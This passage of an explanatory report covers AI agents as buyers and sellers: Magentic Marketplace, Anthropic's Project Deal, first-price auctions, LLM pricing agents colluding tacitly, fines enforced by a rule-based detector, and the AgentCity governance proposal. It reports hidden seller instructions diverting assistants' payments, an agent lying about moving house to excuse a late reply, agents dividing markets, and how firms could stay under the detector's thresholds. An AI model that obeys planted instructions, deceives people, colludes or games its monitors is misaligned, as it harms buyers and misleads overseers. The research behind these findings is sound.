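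The clearest job for governments is to let software check official identity documents, which Chan considers cheap where digital IDs already exist. The EU's digital identity wallets could serve this purpose. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that the FIDO Alliance and the WE BUILD project see these wallets as a foundation for trust in agents. A verified identity could give a court the name and address that an ERC-8004 registration lacks. However, a verified identity could also let companies or governments link a person's purchases more easily, unless the agent reveals only what each seller needs.

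## Two test markets for AI agents: Magentic Marketplace and Project Deal

A signed permission limits what an agent can spend, but it does not ensure that the agent finds a good price. Grace's agent could have passed every check while paying $360 for tickets that another seller was offering at $250. In an ordinary market, it is hard to tell how often this happens because nobody records the deals an agent missed, so researchers have set up their own markets. Microsoft simulated one, and in another, employees of the AI developer Anthropic let agents trade the employees' real belongings.

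### A simulated market for restaurants and contractors

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which AI agents do all the buying and selling. Assistant agents act for customers, and service agents act for businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

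The software accepts five actions: searching for businesses, sending messages, collecting new messages, proposing an order and paying for it. Only assistants can search and pay, and only service agents can propose orders. These rules leave each assistant free to decide how many businesses to contact and how many offers to compare.

Suppose Irene wants a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The researchers value a satisfied request at twice the average price of the food, so hers is worth $22. They calculate her gain as

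*gain = value × fit − price*,

where fit is 1 if the order meets all her requirements and 0 if it misses any. If her assistant pays $10 at a restaurant with a terrace, she gains $12. If it pays $9 at one without, she loses $9. The main measure, consumer welfare, is the sum of all customers' gains. The scoring is harsh, since a real customer who had to sit indoors would still get lunch.

The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three smaller models that anyone can download. When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. Results were worse with an ordinary keyword search, but the six commercial models still did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and never asks about the seating. Qwen3-14b,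 one of the small models, did badly throughout. It sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought far too much.

### More results and faster sellers

When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Sonnet 4, even though a longer list should help a shopper that never gets tired. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate its ability.

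Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not generally lead to better purchases. The researchers suspect that a longer list leads assistants to talk to more unsuitable businesses, whose offers may arrive first.

The assistants strongly favoured early offers. They took the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever took the third. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, accepting 60% of first offers and 13.3% of third ones. The team estimates that replying first usually gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business's place in the search results mattered much less, at least to the leading models.

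Taking the first of several equal offers doesn't hurt a customer, so the harm depends on how often a better one would have followed. Either way, sellers have a bad incentive, which Bansal summed up in a Microsoft talk on *Magentic Marketplace* as "Speed beats quality." A restaurant that wanted more orders would do better to reply faster than to improve its food.

An automatic rule could remove much of this advantage. The platform could hold all offers until a deadline, then release them together in random order. Customers would wait a little longer, and an assistant might still read only the top offer, but no seller could get to the top by being quick.

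### Sellers who mislead

The researchers also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions by claiming false awards, inventing happy customers, spreading alarm about competitors or planting hidden instructions for the assistants. Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the strongest hidden instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two of the small models, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the cheating business.

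All the customers in these tests faced the same sellers under the same rules, so their protection depended on which model was shopping for them. The market was also easier than a real one in one important way, because the sellers could not learn from one round to the next. *Toolflation* (2026) describes what may happen when they can. Its seller agents rewrote their product descriptions before each of nineteen further rounds, and they distorted the market without instructions to do so. Its buyers ran on much newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

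### What newer models have changed

Microsoft does not appear to have rerun the whole market with 2026 models, so it is unclear whether the newest assistants still accept the first offer. Narrower tests of the other weaknesses have had mixed results.

List order now has little effect on many models' choices. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, had 28 models choose between hotels, using details of 179 real New York hotels. Five weak models chose whichever hotel came first 88% to 100% of the time, while the other 23 responded to the hotels' details. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shoppers strongly preferred the first option, so a platform would be wise to shuffle its lists.

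Bargaining has become more diligent without becoming more successful. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* puts one buyer's agent against one seller's agent and scores the buyer by

*score = (buyer's limit − price) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's minimum)*.

If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $80 scores 0.5 and a price of $98 scores 0.05. In 95% of its purchases, the older GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor pushed back. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did both but still got a poor price in roughly 90% of cases. All four models averaged near zero. Explicitly telling GPT-5.4 to fight for its user raised its score by only 0.12. The test does not settle the question of first offers, because the seller always opened above the buyer's limit and there was no second seller to wait for.

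Misleading claims still work on some recent models. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), adding prestigious names to an option cut the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro's recommendations by up to 32.5%. Claims that a product had sold 50,000 units reduced accuracy by 18.5% to 24.5% across all models tested.

### Snowboards, a ruby and a broken bike

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a test market for which Anthropic, in December 2025, recruited 69 San Francisco employees who had things to sell. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each volunteer then got an agent with $100 to spend in the market, which ran on Slack, the office messaging system. Once trading began, the agents could not consult the volunteers.

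The company ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People handed over the goods after only one run, which was one of the all-Opus runs, and the volunteers did not know which run it was until they had answered a survey about all four. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

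The market worked, but some agents behaved oddly. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another agent was arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its owner's dog, and excused a late reply by claiming it had been busy moving house.

Randomly assigning the models made it possible to measure what a better agent was worth. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was.

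The real run averaged 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases per person. At that rate, someone whose weaker agent lost $2.68 on every sale and $2.45 on every purchase would be about $14 worse off on a $100 budget.

Users could not make up the difference by asking for tougher bargaining. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Aggressive buyers did not pay measurably less.

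### Did the losers notice?

The volunteers rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair and 1 and 7 meant unfair to one party or the other. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could be due to chance.

A third measure is more ambiguous. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and Anthropic asked them to rank the two sets of purchases and sales without telling them which model was which. Seventeen preferred the Opus set and 11 the Haiku set. That split could easily be chance in so small a group, but it might also mean that some people did sense a difference. The survey therefore shows only that any awareness of the disadvantage was too weak to detect with 28 people.

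There are other reasons for caution. The participants were volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues for small sums, and several of them wanted above all to be nice. Anthropic was testing its own products. The price estimates come only from deals the agents reached, so they may overstate the advantage of Opus if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades. Most of the ratings were of deals that never took effect, and people may judge those less carefully than they would a real loss.

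Still, the price gap is in the expected direction. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both were Opus, though the two groups of deals did not necessarily involve the same goods. Shahidi and colleagues hope that agents will use experience from millions of transactions to give an occasional buyer, such as someone who buys a home once a decade, the bargaining power of a professional. Project Deal suggests that this may help people with good agents at the expense of people with worse ones.

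A cheaper model may also trade off price and quality differently. Kireyev estimated how much more per night each model would pay for a hotel rated one point higher out of ten in reviews. GPT-5.4 would pay $107, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version of the same model, would pay $500. Among the models that weighed the options, the average price booked on identical tasks ranged from $247 to $393 a night. The more expensive hotels were not necessarily bad choices, but the models had made this tradeoff for the users.

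### Equal budgets

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving users' agents equal budgets, an idea they base on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The agents would use a special currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing power, access to data or a place at the front of a queue. An agent would bid high for what its user badly wanted and bid little on the rest. Prices would then reflect how much people wanted things rather than how rich they were.

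Suppose Jack and Kate get 100 credits each. Jack's agent wins a block of overnight computing for 70 credits, and Kate's agent wins access to a database for 40. A division passes Dworkin's test of fairness if nobody envies another person's share, including their unspent credits. This one passes if Jack prefers his computing and 30 credits to Kate's database and 60 credits, and Kate also prefers her own share.

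Equal budgets prevent a rich user from outbidding everyone else, provided nobody can buy extra credits with ordinary money. But they do not make the agents equally good at bidding. If Kate's agent had misjudged the competition and paid 90 credits for the database, she would have had 10 left for the rest of the month, even though the same rules applied to her and Jack. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that people without agents would need some other way to be heard.

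Project Deal is an indirect test of the idea. Everyone started with $100 and traded under the same rules, but people with weaker agents did worse. The agents haggled, however. A sealed auction would leave less room for conversational skill, but an agent would still have to work out what its user wanted and how much to bid.

The envy test depends on people knowing what they got and what they could have had. Eleven of the 28 people in Project Deal preferred the set of trades that the weaker model had made for them. If they liked those goods better, the lower prices may not matter much. But if they had not noticed the prices, they would pass the test only because they were badly informed. Tomašev and colleagues would also let agents report the preference on their users' behalf, in which case an agent that had bid badly would be judging its own result.

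### What a first-price auction loses

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Suppose a platform auctions the right to answer a user's question and pays the winner a reward if the answer is good. After costs, agent A expects to make $1.00 from the job and agent B expects $0.80.

If A bids $1.00 and wins, it makes no profit, so it has a reason to bid less. A guesses that B will bid about 60 cents, so it bids 65 cents. B bids 70 cents and wins. The job produces 80 cents of value instead of $1.00, a loss of 20%. The 70 cents that B pays is not part of the loss, since the platform receives it. Bidding below one's true value, which economists call shading, causes no loss if the bidder with the highest value still wins.

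A second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, removes the reason to bid less than the item is worth to the bidder. But the winner has to trust the platform to report the second-highest bid truthfully. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid and so already knows the price, which is an advantage for a rule that strangers are supposed to be able to check.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much value markets like this one lose when bidders shade their bids. In theory the loss can reach about 37%. In the paper's October 2026 simulation, where 110 AI models competed for more than 30,000 prompts, the loss was only 0.8%. It rose to 1.2% when the researchers steered the bidders towards the most wasteful strategies that still made nearly as much profit for each of them. On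 the worst group of prompts, the losses were 4% and 7% respectively. Sending every prompt to the single best model lost 22%.

The losses were small because good models usually had close rivals. If the second-best bidder's value is always at least a fraction *α* of the average best value, the auction is guaranteed to keep at least

1 − (1 − *α*) ÷ *e*

of the possible value, where *e* is about 2.718. With no such rival, *α* is 0 and the guarantee is 63%. With a rival at least half as good, it rises to 82%. In one small market, a strong general model faced three weak specialised ones, and the wasteful strategies lost 5.1% of the value. A similar market with two strong models and two weak ones lost 0.8%.

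These figures are encouraging for platforms, with some reservations. The researchers' software calculated the bids, so the result does not show how well language models would bid on their own. The simulation also left out bidders who coordinate their prices. Its agents competed to do work, whereas Tomašev and colleagues want users' agents to compete for resources.

The figures also don't measure fairness. Trivedi and colleagues count the total value produced, whoever receives it, and assume that users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them and so gain nothing. If agent A won every job and kept all the profit, the auction would score 100%. A platform could therefore publish its auction rules, follow them exactly and waste almost no value, while the same people lost every time.

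### Losses that nobody reports

Most of the safeguards in the earlier cases depended on somebody noticing a problem. Quoine's customer Pulsar pressed for a reversal within hours, and Grace would learn about her Thursday tickets as soon as she looked at them. In a real market, the owner whose Haiku agent sold the broken bike for $38 would have had no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65, so a system that relies on complaints would record a successful sale.

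Records of the sale would not reveal the loss either, because they would show nothing irregular. Anthropic found the difference only because it ran the same market several times with randomly assigned agents, which nobody can do with an ordinary sale.

A platform or regulator could look for such losses by sending out test shoppers, who would give identical requests to different agents and compare what each one bought and paid. Kireyev's hotel test works in much the same way and can assess a new model in a single pass. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for reliable information about agents' performance, but note that consumers will rightly worry about developers gaming the benchmarks. Developers would find it harder to prepare for secret test purchases in live markets than for a published set of tasks.

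A platform could also compare the prices that users of different agents get for the same product, which is cheaper but less reliable. If users with weaker agents pay more, their agents may be bargaining badly, or the users may live further away or be in more of a hurry. Randomly assigning agents to users would separate these explanations, but few customers would agree to have a worse agent.

Finding a gap would not settle who should act on it. None of the Haiku agents' deals broke a rule, and the owners had authorised them in advance. A loss of $2.68 on one sale is too small for anyone to sue over, although across a million sales it would total nearly $2.7 million. A platform could publish the results and let people switch, which would help those who can afford a better model. It could instead give every user the same agent, as in the all-Opus runs, but a fault in that agent would affect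 all of them at once.

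## An experiment in stopping collusion with published penalties

In the two test markets, some customers got poor deals because their own agents bargained badly. Customers can also pay too much when sellers' agents stop competing with each other. Collusion is coordination between competitors that harms others, with or without an explicit agreement, and AI agents can collude without exchanging messages.

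Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether published penalties could prevent collusion. They put language models in charge of two competing firms and compared three regimes: no rules, a written prohibition, and rules that software enforced with fines.

### How two firms divide a market

The idea for the experiment came from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's simulated market, two firms make the same two products. Each round, each firm's model chooses how much of each product to make, and the total quantity of each product determines its price. Economists call this a Cournot market. The models see the results of recent rounds and can leave notes for themselves, but cannot communicate with each other. They are told to maximise long-run profit, and they don't know how many rounds there will be.

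Suppose Laura's firm can make a chair for $40 and a table for $50, while Mark's firm can make a table for $40 and a chair for $50. With Lin and colleagues' numbers, the price of either product is

*price = 100 − total quantity ÷ 2*.

Under competition, each firm chooses its most profitable quantities given what the other makes. Laura makes about 46.7 chairs and 26.7 tables, and Mark does the reverse. Buyers get 73.3 units of each product at $63.33 each. Laura earns $23.33 on each chair and $13.33 on each table, for a total of about $1,444 a round. Mark earns the same total.

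If Laura makes only chairs and Mark makes only tables, each has a monopoly. Laura then does best by making 60 chairs, which sell for $70 each and earn her 60 × $30 = $1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about $356 more a round, while buyers get fewer goods at higher prices.

Laura could earn an extra $200 for one round by also making 20 tables, even though the price of tables would fall to $60. But Mark could respond by making chairs again, and once they were back in full competition, she would lose $356 every round. A firm that cares about future profit may therefore avoid making its rival's product, even without any agreement between them.

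Lin and colleagues first ran the experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the firm with the lower cost for a product took over that product's market in all ten runs reported for these costs. A later version of the paper covers six newer models. In one run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the market completely, and buyers' total benefit (what they were willing to pay minus what they paid) was 73% of its competitive level. In another run, a firm using Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a note to check whether its rival was "attempting coordination or market division".

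Nobody had told the models to collude, but the prompt did mention that making little or none of a product could be justified if this increased profit.

### How large a fine has to be

A firm that cares only about profit has no reason to collude if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write this as

*p × S ≥ gain*,

where *p* is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty and *S* is the size of the penalty. Suppose the software fines Laura 35% of her profit whenever it catches her. On a profit of $1,800 the fine is $630, so the condition becomes

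*p* × 630 ≥ 356.

The fine deters her if the software catches her at least 56% of the time. With a fine of 75% of profit, catching her 26% of the time is enough, and with a fine of 100%, 20% is enough.

False alarms weaken this deterrent. If the software also wrongly fined honest firms in one round out of ten, Laura would expect to lose about $51 a round even if she didn't collude. The 35% fine would then deter her only if the chance of catching her when she colluded were at least 64%. Delay weakens the deterrent too. If the software takes four rounds to react, the penalty has to exceed four rounds of gains from collusion, about $1,422.

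Competition authorities increase the chance of detecting collusion partly by rewarding confessions. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, give the example of the truck maker MAN, which revealed a European cartel and so avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. That approach is less useful against agents that have never made an agreement. They have no secret meeting or email to confess to, so the evidence has to come from the market.

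### The rule file, the detector and the penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues put their rules in a public file that software can read. The file lists the five states a firm can be in (active, warned, fined, credited or suspended), the permitted moves between them and the conditions for each. The enforcement software can do only what the file allows, and the file stays fixed during a run. A short code computed from the file, like the one AP2 computes from a basket, shows which version was in force.

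A program called the Oracle looks for evidence of collusion. It does not use a language model, only fixed thresholds applied to public market data. It looks for four patterns:

- the firms change their quantities in the same direction at the same time
- the firms make unusually similar quantities for several rounds
- one firm dominates the sales of a product
- a firm makes mostly one product

The Oracle measures dominance with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. Under competition, Laura sells 64% of the chairs and Mark sells 36%, so the HHI is 0.64² + 0.36², or about 0.54. If Laura sells all of them, the HHI is 1.

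A second program, the Controller, moves firms up a ladder of penalties:

| Step | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Warning | A public notice, with no charge |
| Fine | 35%, then 75%, then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200 |
| Suspension | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds |

Warnings and suspensions expire, and a fined firm can reduce its penalty with a credit earned through two rounds of good conduct. It gets no relief while the HHI is above 0.65, which corresponds to a market split of about 77% to 23%.

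An audit log records each step, including the steps the Controller refused to take. Programs can add entries to the log but cannot rewrite them, and each entry identifies the case and the version of the rules. An outsider can therefore check whether a particular fine followed the published file.

Suspension is an awkward penalty in a market with two firms, because it leaves the other firm with a monopoly. If the Controller suspended Mark, Laura would be the only seller of chairs and tables. Her most profitable prices would be $72.50 for chairs and $77.50 for tables, given that each firm can make at most 100 units a round, so buyers would pay more than they had during the collusion.

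### Results of the three regimes

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two firms used the same model in three of the six pairings and different models in the other three. Each regime had 90 runs.

The written prohibition covered coordinating quantities, dividing the market and restricting output. It included a warning that someone might monitor the firms' decisions, but no penalties. The researchers graded each run by how far the firms had specialised and how concentrated the sales of each product were. A run counted as severe collusion if, for example, a firm put more than about 84% of its output into one product, compared with 64% under competition.

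| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% of runs | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The prohibition reduced severe cases only from 45 to 40, which could easily be due to chance. When both firms used GPT-5 Mini, the average collusion score was higher with the prohibition than without it. Enforced penalties reduced severe cases to five and lowered the average score in all six pairings.

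Publishing the penalties was not enough to deter many agents, which seem to have changed course only after the Controller acted against them. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also refused 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for enough rounds in a row. By round 25, one firm run by GPT-5 Mini had paid more than $3,000 in fines and was facing a fine rate of 100%.

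The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the fines. Under the enforced rules, each firm also received a notice every round with its current status, its progress towards relief and advice to diversify. Firms under the written prohibition got the same fixed text every round. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the fines from that of regular feedback.

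### Divided markets and harmed buyers

The firms' profits were 16% lower with enforced penalties than with no rules, but the fines account for part of that difference. The main results don't include the prices buyers paid, and the profit figures leave some doubt about how much the collusion had been costing buyers.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not state how many rounds their runs lasted. Two competing firms would together earn $2,889 a round, or $72,222 over 25 rounds. The firms with no rules averaged $79,829, 11% more than the 25-round figure. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, however, these supposedly colluding firms earned less than competing firms would have.

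This is possible because firms can divide a market and still produce too much. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that the firms in the original experiment often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If each firm favors a different product, buyers get 85 units of each and the price falls to $57.50, below the competitive price. The grading system would still count this as severe collusion because it scores how far the firms have divided the market, but harm to buyers also depends on the total quantity.

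A further question is whether such firms are colluding in the usual sense. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that a cartel exists only if its members punish anyone who cheats. They test for this by copying a running market, forcing one agent to cut its price in the copy, and comparing how its rival behaves in the two markets. If both firms charge $1.81 and one drops to $1.63, a rival that enforces high prices should cut its price too.

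Only one of the nine pricing agents that Tran and Yu tested without special training punished the cheat. Several of the others kept prices high through simple habits, such as choosing a familiar number whatever the currency unit. Buyers pay the same high price either way, but the remedy may differ, because a better model might drop such habits but in a real cartel might only become more skilful at enforcement.

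### Staying just below the threshold

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based the Oracle's thresholds on the known competitive and monopoly outcomes, then refined them in pilot runs. A real regulator would rarely know firms' costs well enough to calculate those outcomes. The researchers also acknowledge that firms might learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without competing harder.

The experiment did not really test this. The sample notices name the kinds of conduct that the Oracle monitors but not its numerical thresholds, so the agents apparently never had an exact figure to aim at, as they would in a market with truly public rules.

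The chairs and tables show what firms could gain from knowing the figures. Suppose Laura and Mark keep the same market shares as under competition but both cut their output by 23%. They can compare this with other arrangements:

| Arrangement | HHI | Price | Each firm's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.54 | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| One product each | 1.00 | $70.00 | $1,800 |
| A 77% to 23% split of each product | 0.65 | $71.13 | $1,667 |
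| Competitive shares, with lower output | 0.54 | $71.82 | $1,588 |

In the last arrangement, the HHI and the mix of products are the same as under competition. Two of the Oracle's tests would therefore find nothing, and the researchers' grading system would report no evidence of collusion. The firms would still keep 40% of the gain from dividing the market, and buyers would pay the highest price in the table. The Oracle might detect it if both firms cut output at once, but they could cut gradually or take turns.

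Firms could also exploit the free warning. In the runs with penalties, the first penalty took effect in about round 5 on average, and one sample warning lasted six rounds. Laura and Mark could divide the market for four rounds, compete for six while under a warning, and then start again. They would never pay a fine, yet each would earn about $142 a round more than under steady competition. They would have to restart at the same time, but a published expiry date would make that easier.

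There is no clear sign that the agents did any of this. The average HHI in the runs with penalties was about 0.63, just under the 0.65 limit for relief, but individual runs varied widely and the closeness may be a coincidence.

Secret thresholds would be harder to exploit but would lose the predictability of published rules. A regulator could instead publish a rule that depends on the harm, so firms gain nothing by rearranging their market shares.

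### Other penalties

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a penalty of that kind. Two firms run by DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices, and the penalty grew with the amount they had overcharged and with the chance of detection. Garra measured prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price:

| Measure | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
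| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 |
| Penalty based on the overcharge | 0.08 |

These figures come from agents whose prompt told them not to undermine profitability. A different prompt, which reminded agents that lower prices usually increase sales, led to prices slightly below the competitive level even without regulation. Garra ran each condition only seven times per prompt, and the simulated regulator knew the competitive price.

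The agents in Garra's experiment did not know about the penalty formula. They only saw their profits fall, and their notes contained no clear sign that they had worked out why. A penalty can therefore work without being published, at least on agents that learn from their results.

Small fines seem to do very little. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a pricing game in which another language model, called a warden, set the fines. The fines were only a few per cent of profit, and the firms' extra profit fell from 44% of the monopoly gain to 39%, a drop that could be due to chance. The deterrence condition helps explain this. In Laura's market, a fine of 5% would cost her $90, so she would gain from collusion even if the software caught her every time.

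The same experiments suggest that whether written prohibitions fail depends partly on the model. A small DeepSeek model raised its average price from $1.67 to $1.90 when told to avoid collusion, while GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions. A prohibition might therefore work better with newer models than it did with the three in *Institutional AI*.

Reading the agents' reasoning did not help to detect collusion. The researchers altered the DeepSeek model's internal calculations so that its behavior ranged from competitive to very collusive. Another model that read the written reasoning estimated the chance of collusion at between 32% and 34% across this range. The researchers therefore want firms to have an agent's behavior tested and certified before letting it make market decisions. The tests would have to stay secret and change often.

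Nobody appears to have repeated the whole *Institutional AI* experiment independently. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) adapted that experiment's warnings, fines and suspensions to a market in which 18 agents bartered goods and could cheat by taking a delivery without sending anything back. Over 200 rounds, honest agents gained an average of 1,288 points with these penalties, compared with 1,209 when agents could only talk to each other and 1,556 when a neutral program carried out both sides of a trade together. Each figure comes from a single run.

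That program worked well because it made cheating impossible whenever both sides used it. Collusion is harder to make impossible, since each firm has to decide for itself how much to produce. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) tried something close to that in a market where collusion had pushed prices to as much as twice the competitive level. They made the few largest firms follow a formula that set their output at the most profitable level given recent market results, and prices returned to the competitive level. But a regulator who imposed such a formula would take a basic business decision away from those firms.

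### More firms and mixed models

Collusion is usually harder to sustain with more sellers, so a test with two firms may exaggerate the problem. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found some support for this. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two agents based on DeepSeek-R1, 36% above it with three, 11% with four and 3% with five.

Some differences between agents also reduced collusion. With two sellers, the price increase dropped to 10% when one agent optimized only for immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less market data than the other. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one had almost no effect, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices.

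However, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found strong collusion among four sellers in tests of cheap models from different companies. When all four used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for a DeepSeek model. Sellers using GPT-5 Nano captured none of it because they raised prices so far that they lost too many customers. A regulator therefore could not assume that having four sellers prevents collusion, or that low profits mean low prices.

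In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price that the others followed, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and took more of the sales. A fine for leading prices upwards would therefore miss the firms that gained most from the higher prices.

Most evidence from real markets concerns older pricing software. Assad and colleagues, whom Lee cites, found that in places in Germany with two competing petrol stations, profit margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

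### Who could impose the penalties

A competition authority could not simply adopt the rule file from *Institutional AI*. The law in the world's largest economies punishes explicit agreements to collude, but collusion without an agreement is largely legal, as *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* points out. Lawmakers would have to create a new offence based on market results without punishing firms that specialise because they are good at making one product.

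An online marketplace could act sooner by putting the penalties in its terms, as Quoine could have done with its rule on extreme prices. But a marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale may not mind high prices, so someone else would need to check its thresholds and its log.

The rule file avoids one difficulty from the *Quoine* case, because the fine comes out of the profits of the firm that used the agent, regardless of what any programmer or manager knew. This gives the firm a reason to find an agent that competes, whoever built the model. But none of the file's five states involves a review by a person, so a firm that the Oracle wrongly flagged could only improve its figures and wait for relief. The researchers alone wrote the file and could change it between runs, whereas AgentCity would let the agents write rules themselves.

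## AgentCity: a proposal for agents that write their own rules

Separation of powers is the constitutional idea that different bodies should make the laws, carry them out and judge disputes about them. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to markets of AI agents. Agents would propose rules and vote on them, software would run the approved rules as smart contracts, and people would judge disputes.

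AgentCity is designed for markets in which no single firm controls all the agents. If the agents plan the work, do it and judge the results themselves, outsiders cannot check any of these steps. An earlier paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, calls this problem the "Logic Monopoly" and argues for solving it with new institutions for agents rather than better training of each model. AgentCity would require agents to put their decisions into contracts that people can read, even though nobody can read the agents' reasoning.

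### Who may change which rules

AgentCity has three levels of contract, and each level must comply with the ones above it:

| Level | What it covers | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational contracts | The market's purpose, its hard limits, and each agent's identity and owner | People only, through a human panel |
| Meta-contracts | The procedures for voting, doing work and judging disputes | People only |
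| Operational contracts | A single job, with its tasks, budgets, deadlines and quality standards | Agents, by vote |

Agents therefore decide what work to do and how to divide it, but they have no say in how the system counts votes, calculates reputations or sets penalties. This is closer to planning a project than to making laws, and Ruan and Zhang accept that their claim of self-government covers only decisions about the work. The agents don't write the code either. A clerk called the Codifier turns an approved plan into a contract by filling in a template. It is one of four AI agents that the system supplies to run the procedures, none of which can vote.

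There is good reason to prevent agents from changing some rules. *Constitutional Choice* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024) describes a simulated society, MalDemopolis, where agents could change the rule on who counted as a citizen, which let a majority turn on a minority. The paper recommends having fixed rules for how other rules can change and keeping questions of citizenship separate from ordinary decisions.

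### One job, from proposal to vote

Ruan and Zhang give the example of a job with three tasks: fetching a list of web pages, sorting the pages by topic and compiling a report. Any working agent may propose a plan, but at least five agents must sponsor it. One clerk publishes data on past performance, and the agents take a straw poll and debate for up to three rounds in random order. Each agent then ranks all the plans. The vote is valid if at least 60% of agents take part.

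Suppose 100 agents rank three plans like this:

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

If agents could name only their favourite, plan A would win with 40 votes, although the other 60 agents like it least. AgentCity uses the Copeland method, which compares the plans in pairs. Plan B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, so B wins.

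Ranked votes are harder to manipulate, but no reasonable voting rule prevents all tactical voting, and the researchers aim only to make manipulation cost more than it gains. At the prototype's settings, it would be cheap. Each agent has one vote, and registering an agent requires a refundable deposit of about $2.50, so an owner could get 50 votes by depositing about $125.

Software then checks whether the winning plan stays within its budget, requires skills that agents have, respects the separation of powers and puts the tasks in a workable order. The researchers say this makes unconstitutional rules "impossible, not merely punishable", but that is true only of breaches the four tests cover. For example, a plan to collect and publish strangers' private photographs could pass all four tests.

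### Bids, checks and payment

Agents next bid for each task. With the paper's standard weights, the score is

*score = 0.6 × reputation × match + 0.4 × (1 − price ÷ budget)*.

Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and match measures how well the agent's skills suit the task. Suppose the budget for fetching the pages is $1,000. Nora's agent has a reputation of 0.8 and a match of 0.9, and asks for $700. Oscar's agent has the same match but is new, so its reputation is 0.5, and it asks for $500.

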